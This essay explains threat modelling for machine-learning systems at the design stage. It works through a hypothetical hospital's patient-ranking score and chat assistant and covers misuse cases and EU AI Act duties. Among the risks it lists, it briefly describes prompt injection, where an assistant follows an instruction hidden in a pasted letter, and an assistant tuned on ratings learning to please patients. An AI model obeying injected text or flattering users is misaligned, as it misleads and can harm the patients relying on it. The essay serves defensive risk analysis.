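# Threat modelling for machine-learning systems at the problem-definition stage

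## What threat modelling is and why it starts before there is a model

Threat modelling is a structured way of working out what could go wrong with a system and what to do about it. It developed in software security, and teams now also apply it to privacy, web standards and machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners define it as analysing "representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics".

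A drawing or a page of prose can represent a system, so a team can start threat modelling before it has built anything. For a machine-learning system, the earliest useful time is the problem-definition stage, when the team settles the purpose, the users, the data needs and the objective (the quantity that training will make the model predict well or maximise). The model is the trained part of the system, which turns a record into a number or a question into an answer. Some serious dangers come directly from the decisions made at this stage and need no attacker.

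A hypothetical hospital group is planning two machine-learning systems. The first would score chronically ill patients to choose who gets extra care, because the group has only enough nurses for a few hundred of them. A model would use each patient's records to predict who will need the most help next year. Somebody has proposed training it to predict the cost of each patient's care, because the billing office already has those figures. The second system is a chat assistant that would answer patients' questions between appointments. Patients would rate the answers, and the developers would tune the assistant to earn high ratings. So far the group has a two-page proposal and a whiteboard sketch, but it hasn't collected data or trained a model.

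### The four questions

Most threat modelling today follows four questions that Adam Shostack, a security specialist who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014. A team asks what it is working on, what can go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether it did a good job. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) defends the exact wording of each question.

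People usually answer "What are we working on?" with a picture, often a data-flow diagram, which shows where data is stored and where it moves. Shostack accepts any sketch that helps people agree on what they are discussing, but he insists on "working on" rather than "building". A team that asks what it is building tends to consider the whole system, including finished parts, and then spends its meetings reopening old decisions. The hospital group has no finished parts yet, which is much of the reason to start now. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft for the groups that write the web's technical standards, adds a question about who may use the system or be affected by it. That question is very important for the score because nurses will use it and patients will be helped or harmed by it without ever seeing it.

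The question "What can go wrong?" is deliberately loose, because Shostack wants executives and engineers to answer it in their own words without arguing over what counts as a threat. The question about what to do is nearly as open. A team can reduce a risk, remove it, accept it or pass it to someone else, and it can also decide to leave something out. Shostack gives the example of a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents. The company would do better not to collect them, because it takes on a heavy duty to protect data that it will never use again.

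Shostack reads "Did we do a good job?" as two questions: whether the work was effective and whether it was efficient. He thinks the Manifesto's version, "Did we do a good enough job?", helps beginners but somewhat weakens the long-term view. W3C sets the standard according to the stage the work has reached. That seems right for a team with a two-page proposal, because the team cannot produce a complete analysis and would waste time trying.

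### Assets, adversaries, threats, hazards and harms

The vocabulary comes from two trades, security and safety engineering, and their usage does not quite match.

An *asset* is anything the team wants to protect, such as patients' records. Microsoft's standard advice, *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, also counts intangible things such as customers' trust. An *adversary* is a person or organisation that does damage or intends to, such as a thief who wants to sell the records. *Appendix C Glossary of Terms* reprints a similar definition from NIST, the US standards agency. A *threat* is a way in which the system could be attacked, be misused or cause harm by itself. For example, a stranger might, in conversation, get the assistant to reveal somebody's diagnosis.

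*Hazard* is a term from safety engineering. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines it as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. The definition separates the state from the loss because engineers control only the state. The operators of a nuclear plant can prevent a release of radioactive material, but they cannot control the wind. In the hospital's case, the hazard is a ranking that places very ill patients below the cut-off. Whether one of them comes to *harm*, say by collapsing at home with no nurse due to visit, depends partly on things outside the group's control, such as whether a relative drops in.

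### Attacks, misuse and harm from a system that works

A patient might get no nurse for several different reasons. An outsider might attack the system by breaking into the hospital's database and altering the records the model learns from, so that certain patients rise in the ranking. The finance office might misuse the score to steer expensive patients towards other hospitals. The score would then be working as built, but for a purpose its developers never had in mind. The system can also do harm while working as built, without any attack or misuse. The model might predict costs accurately, but some very ill patients have cost little because they live far from a clinic and seldom reach it. They score low, so the nurses go to others.

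Safety engineers have long known about this kind of harm, in which no part fails. Leveson and Thomas describe how car ferries in Washington state once came to a standstill because a rental company had fitted its cars with anti-theft devices. The devices worked as designed, disabling any car that moved with its engine off, but parked cars on a moving ferry also move with their engines off.

Discussions of machine learning often conflate these cases. In *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack observes that some people who discuss "threat modeling machine learning" mean threats to the systems and others mean threats from them. Theft of a model is a threat to it, while a phishing email that a model writes is a threat from it. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) instead divides problems by intention, putting accidents under safety and hostile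 acts under security. Misuse can then fall under either. Relying on a chatbot's wrong medical advice is a safety problem, while tricking a chatbot into writing malicious code is a security problem. The division is reasonable, but if an organisation has separate safety and security offices, each can easily assume that the other is handling misuse.

Security teams tend to see only the attack, partly because of the templates they use. Microsoft's advice on design reviews describes threat modelling as "thinking like an attacker", and its recipe for a well-written threat begins with the threat actor who exploits the weakness. When a score passes over sick patients, there is no such actor to name. Of the 22 definitions in NIST's glossary entry for *threat*, 14 also tie a threat to unauthorised access, to the destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or to denial of service, none of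 which happens when an accurate score has a badly chosen target.

Even threat modelling of a medical system can leave out the design stage, when somebody decides what the model should predict. *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Jaal and Bahsi, 2025) analyses a healthcare system whose owner develops the model in-house, using a diagram with ten processes and twenty-five data flows. It covers both conventional cyberattacks and attacks on models, as Jaal and Bahsi intended. They left the design stage out of the diagram because it consists of experts' actions and not of well-defined data flows.

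Thinking like an attacker makes sense because attackers look for the assumption that the designers forgot to check. Microsoft warns that a checklist alone will miss flaws that only this way of thinking catches. But the Manifesto lists focusing too much on adversaries among the habits that spoil threat modelling.

### From ordinary software to machine learning

Microsoft's guidance over the years shows fairly well how the view of threat modelling widened. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) dates the company's written threat-modelling methods to 1999. By 2008 its engineers were drawing data-flow diagrams and checking each element against STRIDE, a list of six kinds of security threat. The method suits software that does the same thing each time it gets the same input.

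*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) applied threat modelling to machine learning. It told Microsoft's teams to assume that somebody had tampered with the training data, and called such poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time. Most of its review questions concern attacks, such as how the team would notice tampering, who can contribute data, and what happens if someone copies the model. A few are broader, such as the one about the impact of a false negative, but none concerns whether the team has picked the right thing to predict.

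Shostack welcomed the guidance two months later, in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), but he found very little in it on bias. He thought three of the eight questions about harm to customers were about trolling or bad publicity. He also worried that so many review questions implied a security adviser who arrives at the end of a project. Part of his remedy was to reword the questions, so that "how would you know" that someone has poisoned your data becomes "how will you know", which a team can discuss before it has any data.

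In February 2026, Microsoft extended its secure-development process to business processes and user-interface design, arguing that AI risks often originate there (Microsoft, 2026). Security staff had traditionally left both to other departments. Later that month, Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* explained why AI, especially generative AI, upsets the older practice.

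The hospital's assistant illustrates most of the reasons. It may answer the same question differently on different days, so the team has to consider a range of behaviour, including rare and severe mistakes. The team must also expect worse answers in languages for which the model had little training data. The assistant takes in instructions and data as one stream of text, so if a patient pastes in a letter, the model may follow a sentence in it as an instruction, where ordinary software would treat the whole letter as data. Attackers exploit this with a technique called prompt injection. If the developers let the assistant book appointments or remember earlier conversations, one mistake can spread through several systems before anybody notices.

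Microsoft also added accidental misuse to its guidance, in which nobody intends harm. Users overestimate what the system knows, apply its answers outside the setting it was designed for, or accept mistakes because the design makes them hard to spot. The list of assets therefore now begins with users' safety and trust, and Microsoft advises teams to decide early which actions the system must never take. Not all of the company's advice reflects this change. *Complete AI threat modeling*, a condensed version, includes overreliance among the problems but then has teams "map misuse scenarios based on adversarial intent", which would miss a patient who trusts the system too much.

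All this fits the assistant better than the score. A conventional risk score returns the same number for the same record and follows no instructions, so what is new about generative AI hardly affects it. The February account also has no step for examining what a model learns to predict. According to that account, threat modelling succeeds only when it starts from the system as it really operates, not the simplified version in design documents. This bears directly on early work, because only the design documents exist at the problem-definition stage.

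### What a team can see before there is a model

Microsoft's warning holds for many threats, but not for those that follow from a system's purpose. *Inherent Threats* (Shostack, 2024) offers a way to identify these by placing threats on a scale from accidental to inherent. A cloud folder left open to the internet is an accident, and an engineer can close it. A banking app that can send money to the wrong place has an inherent threat, because the app's purpose is to send money. Finding inherent threats doesn't require deep analysis, and Shostack notes that executives tend to name them when asked what can go wrong.

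*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a stage with little or no technical work, in which business executives, product managers and lawyers may be more involved than they are later. The team still makes large decisions at this stage: whether it needs machine learning at all, whether the model will assist people or replace their judgement, what the inputs and outputs will be, and which uses are off limits. The playbook recommends writing down each decision and listing the nuance lost when a goal becomes a machine-learning task. For example, the hospital group loses much of what it means by "patients who need a nurse" if it has the model predict "patients who will cost the most".

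They also suggest asking whether the model could hurt people both when it fails and when it works. One of their cases is a model that Stanford researchers trained to predict sexual orientation from photographs of faces. A one-sentence description of that task is enough to see that a wrong label can ruin someone's life, and that a correct one can too in a country where being gay is a crime.

A candidate objective gives the team something more definite to examine, especially alongside alternatives. *From Business Problems to AI Solutions* (2026) recommends laying out several formulations of the same business problem, discarding those that lack suitable data or break a requirement such as fairness, and revisiting the choice if the data later prove insufficient. The hospital group could compare predicted cost with predicted emergency admissions, or with nurses' own assessments of need. It could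 also consider not using a model. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes questions for leaders about which alternatives without AI they considered and whom they consulted.

So the group can already see that a limited number of nursing places will leave some people out, that cost may be a poor measure of need, that an assistant tuned on ratings may learn to please, and that patients may act on a wrong answer. It cannot yet tell how often the score will be wrong for a given group of patients, which wording would get round the assistant's safeguards, whether nurses will follow the ranking blindly, or where an engineer will misconfigure a server. Finding these things out takes a design, a trained model or real users, and the team will have to ask the four questions again when it has them.

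### What a late change costs

The usual argument for starting threat modelling early is that it saves money. Shostack compares it to the carpenter's rule of measuring twice and cutting once, Leveson and Thomas promise to spare teams costly rework, and W3C and Microsoft make a similar argument. The evidence that early work generally saves money is weaker than the argument's popularity suggests. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) studied 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that issues teams resolved in a later phase did not take consistently or substantially more effort than those they resolved soon after introducing them.

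A wrong objective is probably worse than the average software issue, though, because so much later work depends on it. Today the hospital group can replace cost with nurses' assessments by editing one line of its proposal. Once it has trained the score on cost, the same change means collecting new outcome data for thousands of patients, retraining and retesting the score, and explaining to the wards why their lists look different. It is also easy to keep the score from the finance office before the office has seen it, and much harder once next year's budget relies on it. Shostack adds that, however hard the repair is, a team that discovers a risk late has fewer choices left and tends to argue about them. He thinks even delaying a release is worthwhile for threats that will lock in a design.

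The mistake may also go unnoticed later. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) points out that fairness evaluations may neither reveal nor fix problems that began when the task was formulated. The hospital group could test whether its score predicts cost equally well for men and women, or for rich and poor districts, and find no problem, because every test treats cost as the right answer.

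## Stating what the model is for

The hospital group needs something outside the model to check the model's objective against, and the natural choice is a written statement of what the score is for. The group's proposal already contains one, but no possible outcome could contradict it.

### A vague purpose and a usable one

The proposal opens like this:

> The score will use machine learning to identify high-risk patients, so that the group can offer proactive care and make the best use of its nurses.

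That sentence is too vague for anyone to object to. "High-risk" might mean likely to die, to need an emergency admission or to be expensive. The sentence would also cover the finance office's plan to steer expensive patients elsewhere, since that too would free up nurses. And if the score did no better than choosing patients at random, the group could still say it was identifying patients and offering them care.

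A usable statement names the decision that the output feeds, the people who act on it and the people it affects. It gives the conditions of use, describes what happens today without the model and sets a result that would count as success. It also lists the excluded uses and the actions the system must never take. For the score, it might read:

> On the first of each month, the score ranks the group's adult patients with a long-term illness by how much nursing help they will need at home over the next twelve months. Care coordinators use the ranking to decide whom to offer one of 400 places on the home-nursing programme. They read a patient's notes before offering or refusing a place, and they can depart from the ranking if they record why. The score affects patients who do and do not get a place, and the relatives who look after them. It covers only patients whose records with the group go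 back at least a year, and coordinators assess everyone else by hand. At present, family doctors nominate patients by letter and coordinators choose from the letters. The score succeeds if, in a six-month trial, nurses who do not know how each patient was chosen find greater need among patients chosen using the score than among those chosen from the letters. Poor and remote districts must also get at least as many places as they do now. Otherwise the group goes back to the letters. Nobody may use the score to set budgets, to discharge patients or to direct them to other hospitals. The system must never refuse or end a place without a coordinator's decision, and it must never show a score to anyone outside the coordinators' team.

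The group may well get some of these details wrong, but it can now discover the mistakes. Several threats become apparent before anyone opens a dataset.

Most obviously, the statement promises a ranking by need, while the proposal has the model predict cost. Somebody now has to justify predicting cost instead of need, and checking a target variable properly is a separate task. The condition about a year of records, though it seems sensible, does not help a patient who has been registered for ten years but seldom visits a clinic, because that patient's long record contains very little.

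Coordinators can't follow the rule that they read the notes before refusing anyone. The group has thousands of chronically ill patients and 400 places, so almost everybody below the cut-off will miss out without a coordinator opening their file. In practice, most refusals will depend on the score alone. The group could have coordinators read a sample of low-ranked files each month, or let doctors appeal for a patient, but it can't keep describing the score as advice.

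A nurse's visits may keep a patient well enough to move down the monthly ranking, and a system that ended places automatically would then withdraw the nurse because the visits were working. The ban on ending a place without a coordinator's decision helps only if coordinators know to check whether the visits are the reason a patient moved down.

Because some uses are excluded, the group needs to consider who can see the scores. The billing office supplies the cost figures, so the scores could easily end up in a database that the finance office runs. A written ban won't stop anyone from looking at them there. The group will also have to search separately for other reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning predictable uses outside the stated purpose. Nobody has measured how well the letters work, and unless the group does so before it switches to the score, it won't be able to tell whether the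 score is an improvement.

### Whether to build a model at all

Writing down what happens today keeps open the option of not building the score. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that people who discuss the dangers of AI tend to skip the question of whether a system works. Ethics guidelines concentrate on the malicious use of working products, and fairness researchers look for ways to trade accuracy against fairness, which assumes that the system is accurate. Raji and colleagues argue that a product that doesn't work has no pros and cons to weigh and doesn't deserve its place on the market.

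One study drew 283 cases from a database of more than 800 incidents that journalists had helped to compile, and sorted them by what had gone wrong. Sometimes engineers had made a mistake, sometimes the system failed once people used it, and sometimes a seller had overstated what the system could do. In other cases the task was impossible from the start. No model can read criminality from a face, because there is no plausible link between the two. Predicting crime is impossible in practice because it would take accurate data on when and where crimes occur, whereas police records reflect which crimes victims report and where officers patrol.

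A purpose statement might have caught some engineering failures. In Britain, the exam provider ETS used voice recognition to find people who had sat English tests for somebody else. It classed 58% of the tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office then began cancelling the visas of people with invalid results, without an expert opinion on whether the method worked. Experts' later estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. Anyone defining success in writing would have had to address the students who hadn't cheated.

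Idaho's formula for limiting disabled people's Medicaid assistance had a different fault. The state had to discard two-thirds of its historical records as erroneous or senseless to build it. When people appealed, the officials reviewing their cases felt they had no authority to question the result. The hospital's coordinators could easily come to feel the same way, whatever the statement allows them to do.

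Raji and colleagues collected reported failures, which cannot show how often AI systems fail. They were also writing in 2022, and some of their examples, such as a search engine that confused what to do during a seizure with what not to do, involve much weaker language models than today's. Their argument about practical impossibility holds up better, because a stronger model still has no data on crimes that nobody recorded. The hospital group should ask whether anyone has ever recorded its patients' need for nursing, because better software won't help if nobody has. For the chat assistant, testing is the bigger difficulty. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprints the same classification for general-purpose AI and warns that some problems may appear only in real use, so even an informative test leaves doubt about whether the product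 works.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that the group would still have a lot to justify even if the records existed and the score predicted well. They coined the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future in order to make decisions about that person. They went through 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 likely examples and examined eight closely. One of the eight, Optum's ImpactPro, closely resembles the hospital's score. It predicts healthcare costs, and the prediction determines who enters a programme for high-risk patients.

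The most serious objection to the score is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A college might correctly predict that a student will drop out, but help with coursework is wasted if the student is leaving because they are moving to another city. Likewise, a visiting nurse may be able to do little for the patient who will need the most care next year, while a weekly visit might keep a patient further down the list out of hospital. A model trained on past records of who fared badly does not learn whom a nurse would have helped.

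Wang and colleagues make six other objections. Developers settle for predicting a recorded outcome that differs from the one they care about. They also train the model on people who differ from those it will be used on. Individual futures are hard to predict. Epic, a large health-software company, claimed that its sepsis tool had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but a 2021 study measured 0.63. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who develops the condition above a random patient who does not, so random guessing scores 0.5.) When groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, a model cannot satisfy every reasonable measure of fairness at once. Explaining decisions and hearing appeals use up much of the promised saving. People also change their behaviour to suit the score. A proposal to allocate kidneys by predicted years of life after a transplant failed partly because it would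 have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys while young.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such a system is illegitimate by default, and that its developer has to show how it avoids these flaws. They checked the seven objections against each of the eight systems and found some evidence for all 56 pairings, but they rate that evidence as only partial or circumstantial in 34 of them. They attribute this mostly to company secrecy and a lack of research, but the evidence is still incomplete.

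The best reply is that somebody has to choose who gets the 400 places, and the other ways of choosing are also bad. Johnson and Zhang, whom Wang and colleagues discuss, point out that bureaucratic rules are crude and that agencies seldom test whether the rules achieve their aims. Human judgement is inconsistent and biased. A family doctor who writes a letter for one patient but not another is also making a prediction, which nobody can inspect.

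Kleinberg and colleagues add that some decisions need only a prediction. For example, you can decide whether to carry an umbrella from the chance of rain alone, because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real problem like this. They criticize Kleinberg's main example, in which a model would be used to avoid operating on the tenth of hip and knee patients most likely to die within a year of surgery. By Kleinberg's figures, this would avert 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived past the year, almost four in five of the patients affected.

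The reply counts against a blanket verdict but leaves the burden of proof where Wang and colleagues put it. They concede that a system might be legitimate if no alternative, including shutting it down, would avoid its flaws without causing other serious harm. They also set a lower bar for systems that hand out opportunities than for those that impose burdens. A nursing place is an opportunity, but a very ill patient who goes without one may see that as a burden, and most patients have no other hospital group to turn to. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, Wang and colleagues replaced the phrase "presumptively illegitimate" with the claim that predictive optimization fails on its own terms.

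They also suggest alternatives, and the hospital group could try most of them cheaply. Simple formulas that people can work out by hand often predict about as well as machine learning. The group could award points for age, recent admissions and living alone, and add this formula to its trial as a third method. If it did as well as the score, the group should prefer it, because a patient could check the sum. The group could also hold a lottery among patients who pass a threshold of need, or it could use broad categories that people could understand and argue about, as US states did when Covid vaccines were scarce. Hiring more nurses would make the choice less harsh whichever method the group used.

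### What NIST and Microsoft ask at this point

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary guide, divides risk management into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Map covers most of what belongs in a purpose statement. Under Map, a team documents the system's intended purpose, its setting, the relevant laws, the users and their expectations, and the team's own assumptions. The team also records why the organisation wants the system and how much risk the organisation will tolerate. It then defines the task, the limits of what the system can know, and how people will use and oversee its output.

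In Map, the team also compares expected benefits and costs, including the non-monetary costs of errors, with suitable benchmarks, and estimates how likely and how large each effect on people would be. By the end of Map, the team should know enough to make a first decision about whether to go ahead. For the hospital group, the benchmark is the letters, and the non-monetary costs include a patient's collapse at home, which will not appear in the billing office's records.

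Microsoft's Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template (2022) is a form on which a team describes its system and lists the intended uses. For each use, the team explains how the system would solve the problem, bearing in mind that there may be other valid solutions. It also identifies the people affected, the benefits and harms for each of them, and the role that humans will play. Separate fields cover uses that law or company policy restricts and uses that the system was not designed to support. The team also considers what would happen if the system failed or somebody misused it. It must flag sensitive uses, such as those that could affect a person's life opportunities or cause injury, and the score would qualify for both reasons.

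The template's use-by-use layout would help the group with the assistant, since answering questions about parking and about chest pain carries very different dangers. NIST is more explicit that a team may decide to stop. But a team could fill in either document with sentences as uninformative as the one in the proposal, so the group would do better to write the statement first and copy from it.

### Why the wording has legal force in the EU

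If the hospital group operated in the European Union, the statement could also help determine its legal duties. The EU's AI Act puts heavy obligations on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, controls on training data and detailed documentation. A system can be high-risk because of its intended purpose, which the Act defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The hospital group would be the provider because it is developing the systems for its own use. The legal evidence of the assistant's intended purpose would include the group's instructions, technical documentation, and promotional and sales materials and statements, such as a poster in a waiting room.

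The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how it interprets the definition. Providers should describe the intended use unambiguously. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will deem the intended purpose to include those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning encourage them. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

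Suppose the assistant's terms of service forbid its use for emergencies, while the posters invite patients to ask about any symptom, day or night. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, as the law firm Osborne Clarke notes, so the posters could bring the assistant into that category despite the terms. The group would be safer if the assistant declined to judge how urgent a symptom is and gave the emergency number. The draft takes a similar approach to elections. *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis by the democracy organisation EPD, cites the draft's example of a general chatbot that stays outside the election category by telling users it cannot give voting advice. EPD adds that it is still unclear how far the rule applies to general-purpose chatbots.

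Lawyers have read the passage on broad marketing as a serious change. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) says it in effect creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, which providers may find hard to rebut. WSGR Data Advisor notes that foreseeable misuse alone is not part of a system's intended purpose. The two readings are compatible. Misuse does not give a system a new purpose if its provider consistently describes a narrow use, but a provider that advertises the system for everything cannot disown uses it should have expected.

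The score is more likely than the assistant to be high-risk from the outset. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential public services, including healthcare. If the hospital group is public, or runs the nursing programme for a public body, the score may well qualify. Giving coordinators the final say would not change that, because the European Commission considers that human involvement does not alter a system's purpose. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile individuals, and predicting each patient's health needs is almost certainly profiling. The group could not avoid the classification by having the assistant collect symptoms and pass them to the score, because the Commission would judge the combination as one system.

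EPD's analysis shows a weakness in a law that starts from a system's purpose. The Commission's draft accepts that general recommender systems can influence political opinions, but leaves them out of the election category because nobody intends them to. The hospital group most needs to look for this kind of harm in the score, harm from a system doing its job, and a purpose statement that satisfies the lawyers will not reveal it.

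The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, and EPD expected a final version by the end of the year, but none had appeared by early December. The high-risk duties have been delayed. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated by its research service in October 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as deciding eligibility for public services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

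Lawmakers postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Others remain in draft, including prEN 18228, which covers how a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable. The hospital group will probably have to write its purpose statement before it can read the final guidelines or most of the standards. A score it starts building now could still be in use when the duties begin.

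## Finding the misuse that can be foreseen

The hospital group's purpose statement forbids using the score to set budgets, but a manager who is short of money may do it anyway. The EU's AI Act terms this *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning use that departs from the intended purpose but can result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Once the Act's high-risk duties apply, providers will have to assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of proper use.

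### What counts as foreseeable

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft European standard also known as prEN 18228, repeats the Act's definition. It adds in two notes that foreseeable behaviour includes that of all types of relevant users, and that misuse can be intentional or unintentional. Without the notes, a team might look only for intentional misuse, such as that of the manager who sets budgets by the score despite knowing that the rules forbid it. The group also has to look for unintentional misuse, such as that of a coordinator who takes a low rank as a sign of good health and stops phoning the patient.

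Misuse can also begin with other software. The group's budgeting program might import the scores because it imports everything in the billing database. A patient's personal AI agent might send the assistant a question and pass on the answer without the warning that came with it.

The idea of foreseeable misuse comes from product safety. People stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a manufacturer that tests a chair only for sitting has ignored a predictable use. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises the writers of safety standards, defines such misuse as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from predictable human behaviour. ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, uses almost the same definition. CEN-CENELEC's committee based its draft on this tradition and took some of its terms from ISO 14971. The AI Act's definition also covers misuse that can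 result from interaction with other systems.

The product-safety definition concerns use of the system, so it may not cover a doctor who adds a diagnosis to a patient's record to move the patient up the ranking, since the doctor may never open the score. The group should look for this whether or not it counts as misuse, because another patient still loses a place. The definition also gives no way to tell foreseeable misuse from far-fetched misuse. CEN-CENELEC's draft requires providers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, including under foreseeable misuse, but specifies no acceptable level.

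### Who misuses a system

It helps to search by the misuser's position, because the remedies differ so much. For the hospital's two systems, a first pass might produce this:

| Misuser | The score | The assistant |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider | A thief logs in with a coordinator's password and sells the ranking | A stranger poses as a patient to learn the patient's diagnosis |
| A customer | Another hospital licenses the score and uses it to turn patients away | A patient practises describing pain until the story would earn an opioid prescription |
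| The organisation itself | Managers cut routine care for low scorers | Managers close the nurses' telephone line |
| Someone who trusts the output too much | A coordinator takes a low rank as proof of good health | A patient changes an insulin dose on the assistant's word |
| People whom the output affects, or their helpers | Staff record extra diagnoses to move patients up | Patients learn which words get them an earlier appointment |

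Passwords and encryption may stop the thief, but they don't prevent misuse by the manager, who may be authorised to log in. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) draws a similar distinction between unauthorised access, such as a break-in, and unauthorised use, in which people misuse their legitimate access. A provider can suspend a customer who breaks the terms of use, but the group will find it much harder to stop its own managers, because those who break the rule may also enforce it.

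Too much trust needs a different response, because the patient with the insulin hasn't broken any rule and wouldn't be deterred by one. Staff who exaggerate a diagnosis may be acting out of kindness. A doctor who believes that a patient needs a nurse, and knows that the score will miss this, has a decent reason to exaggerate. The group should treat much of this exaggeration as evidence that the score is wrong, and not only as cheating.

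### What the system adds to each person's means

The next step is to list the actors, what each wants, and what the system would give them that they don't have today. The last item is the easiest to skip and probably the most useful.

An insurer that wants to charge more for patients who will be expensive could use one score per patient instead of obtaining and analysing their medical records. If the group trains the score to predict cost, it will be almost exactly the number the insurer would have calculated for itself. A score trained on nurses' assessments of need would be less convenient for setting prices, so the choice of objective affects misuse as well as accuracy.

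The managers can already see what each department spends. With the score, they would also have a list of patients whose care they could apparently cut without much consequence, and an official-looking reason for choosing those patients.

A family doctor who nominates a patient by letter can already exaggerate, but the coordinator who reads the letter may know that this doctor always does. Under the new system, an extra diagnosis would enter the ranking without a coordinator judging whether to believe it. Because the ranking is monthly, a doctor could also see whether the patient got a place and, if not, add another diagnosis before the next ranking. Doctors with spare time for paperwork would be best placed to do this, and their patients are unlikely to be the ones who most need help.

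### Writing misuse cases

Software teams often describe what a system should do in *use cases*, short accounts of how somebody achieves a goal with it. A *misuse case* describes a sequence of actions that ends in loss for the organisation or someone with a stake in the system. Sindre and Opdahl introduced the idea in a 2000 paper and developed a template for writing misuse cases in a follow-up, *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*. They call the person who carries out the misuse a *mis-actor*.

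They recommend starting with the ordinary use cases, on the grounds that "if there is nothing to use, there is nothing to misuse". The team then adds the main mis-actors and the likely misuses, and checks which misuses depend on the system's normal functions. The full template has well over a dozen fields, but a name and a sentence or two will do at first. For the managers and the score, a fuller version might look like this:

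| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Cut care for low scorers |
| Misuser profile | A senior manager under pressure to save money, with the authority to demand reports and no need for technical skill |
| Use case involved | Rank all eligible patients each month |
| Basic path | The manager obtains the full ranking, sorts it from the bottom and halves the check-ups of the lowest third. Few of them complain, because they seldom visit anyway |
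| Preconditions | The system keeps a score for every patient, and someone outside the coordinators' team can obtain it |
| Assumption | The manager believes that a low score means good health |
| Worst-case threat | Very ill patients who can hardly reach a clinic lose the few appointments they had |
| Capture points | A log of who exports the ranking, and a yearly check on whether low scorers are getting fewer appointments |

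In Sindre and Opdahl's template, a precondition is something the system can control, while an assumption is something it cannot. Both are worth writing down because the misuse fails if either stops being true. In their main example, a crook steals an online shop operator's password. The theft is possible only because the shop has an operator account with special powers and lets the operator log on over the network. The shop could prevent this misuse by changing either arrangement.

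*Capture points* are places where somebody could prevent or detect the misuse. Sindre and Opdahl advise against working these out in detail early on. The requirement is only that something the customer doesn't want shouldn't happen. Deciding how to prevent it is part of design, and a team that starts with defences may commit to a design too soon. The hospital group's proposal should therefore include "managers must not use scores to cut care" now, but the exact format of the export log can be decided later.

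Misuse cases were developed for security, but they can also cover problems that nobody intends. *Misuse Cases* applies the method to car safety and casts the weather as the hostile agent, which leads to requirements for traction control and automatic braking. *Misuse Cases* concedes that this may look frivolous, but defends it by arguing that people have evolved to be good at judging hostile intentions. The hospital group could give the same role to a new billing system that relabels half the diagnoses.

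A bigger problem is that people fill misuse cases with threats that could apply to any system. Dashti and Radomirović (2018), in *An Anti-Pattern for Misuse Cases*, call these "orphans" because they have no parent use case. Some are technical, such as "inject commands", and some are so general that the remedy amounts to "secure it". Dashti and Radomirović found both kinds in published research, including some of Sindre and Opdahl's.

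Their alternative is to follow the logic of one function at a time. Suppose a political party's website lets visitors register, and rejects any email address that already has an account. Anybody can enter a public figure's address and learn from the error message whether that person has joined. The team can find this flaw without knowing which programming language the site will use. It could fix the problem by showing everyone the same message and emailing the details to the address entered. But then a prankster could flood strangers with confirmation emails, so the site also needs to limit how many it sends. Each fix adds a new function that the team has to examine too.

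Dashti and Radomirović argue from worked examples and do not measure whether teams find more misuse with their method. Evidence about misuse cases in general is also thin. *Industrial experiences with Misuse Cases*, a thesis based on workshops and interviews with one software team working on security, found the method easy to learn and use, with good results.

### Past incidents and different designs

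The group should then compare each misuse case with records of past incidents. NIST recommends using real data and case studies to fill gaps in a list of misuses, and collecting information on how often people misuse similar deployed systems. A public database of AI incidents, like the one Raji and colleagues used, is a reasonable place to start.

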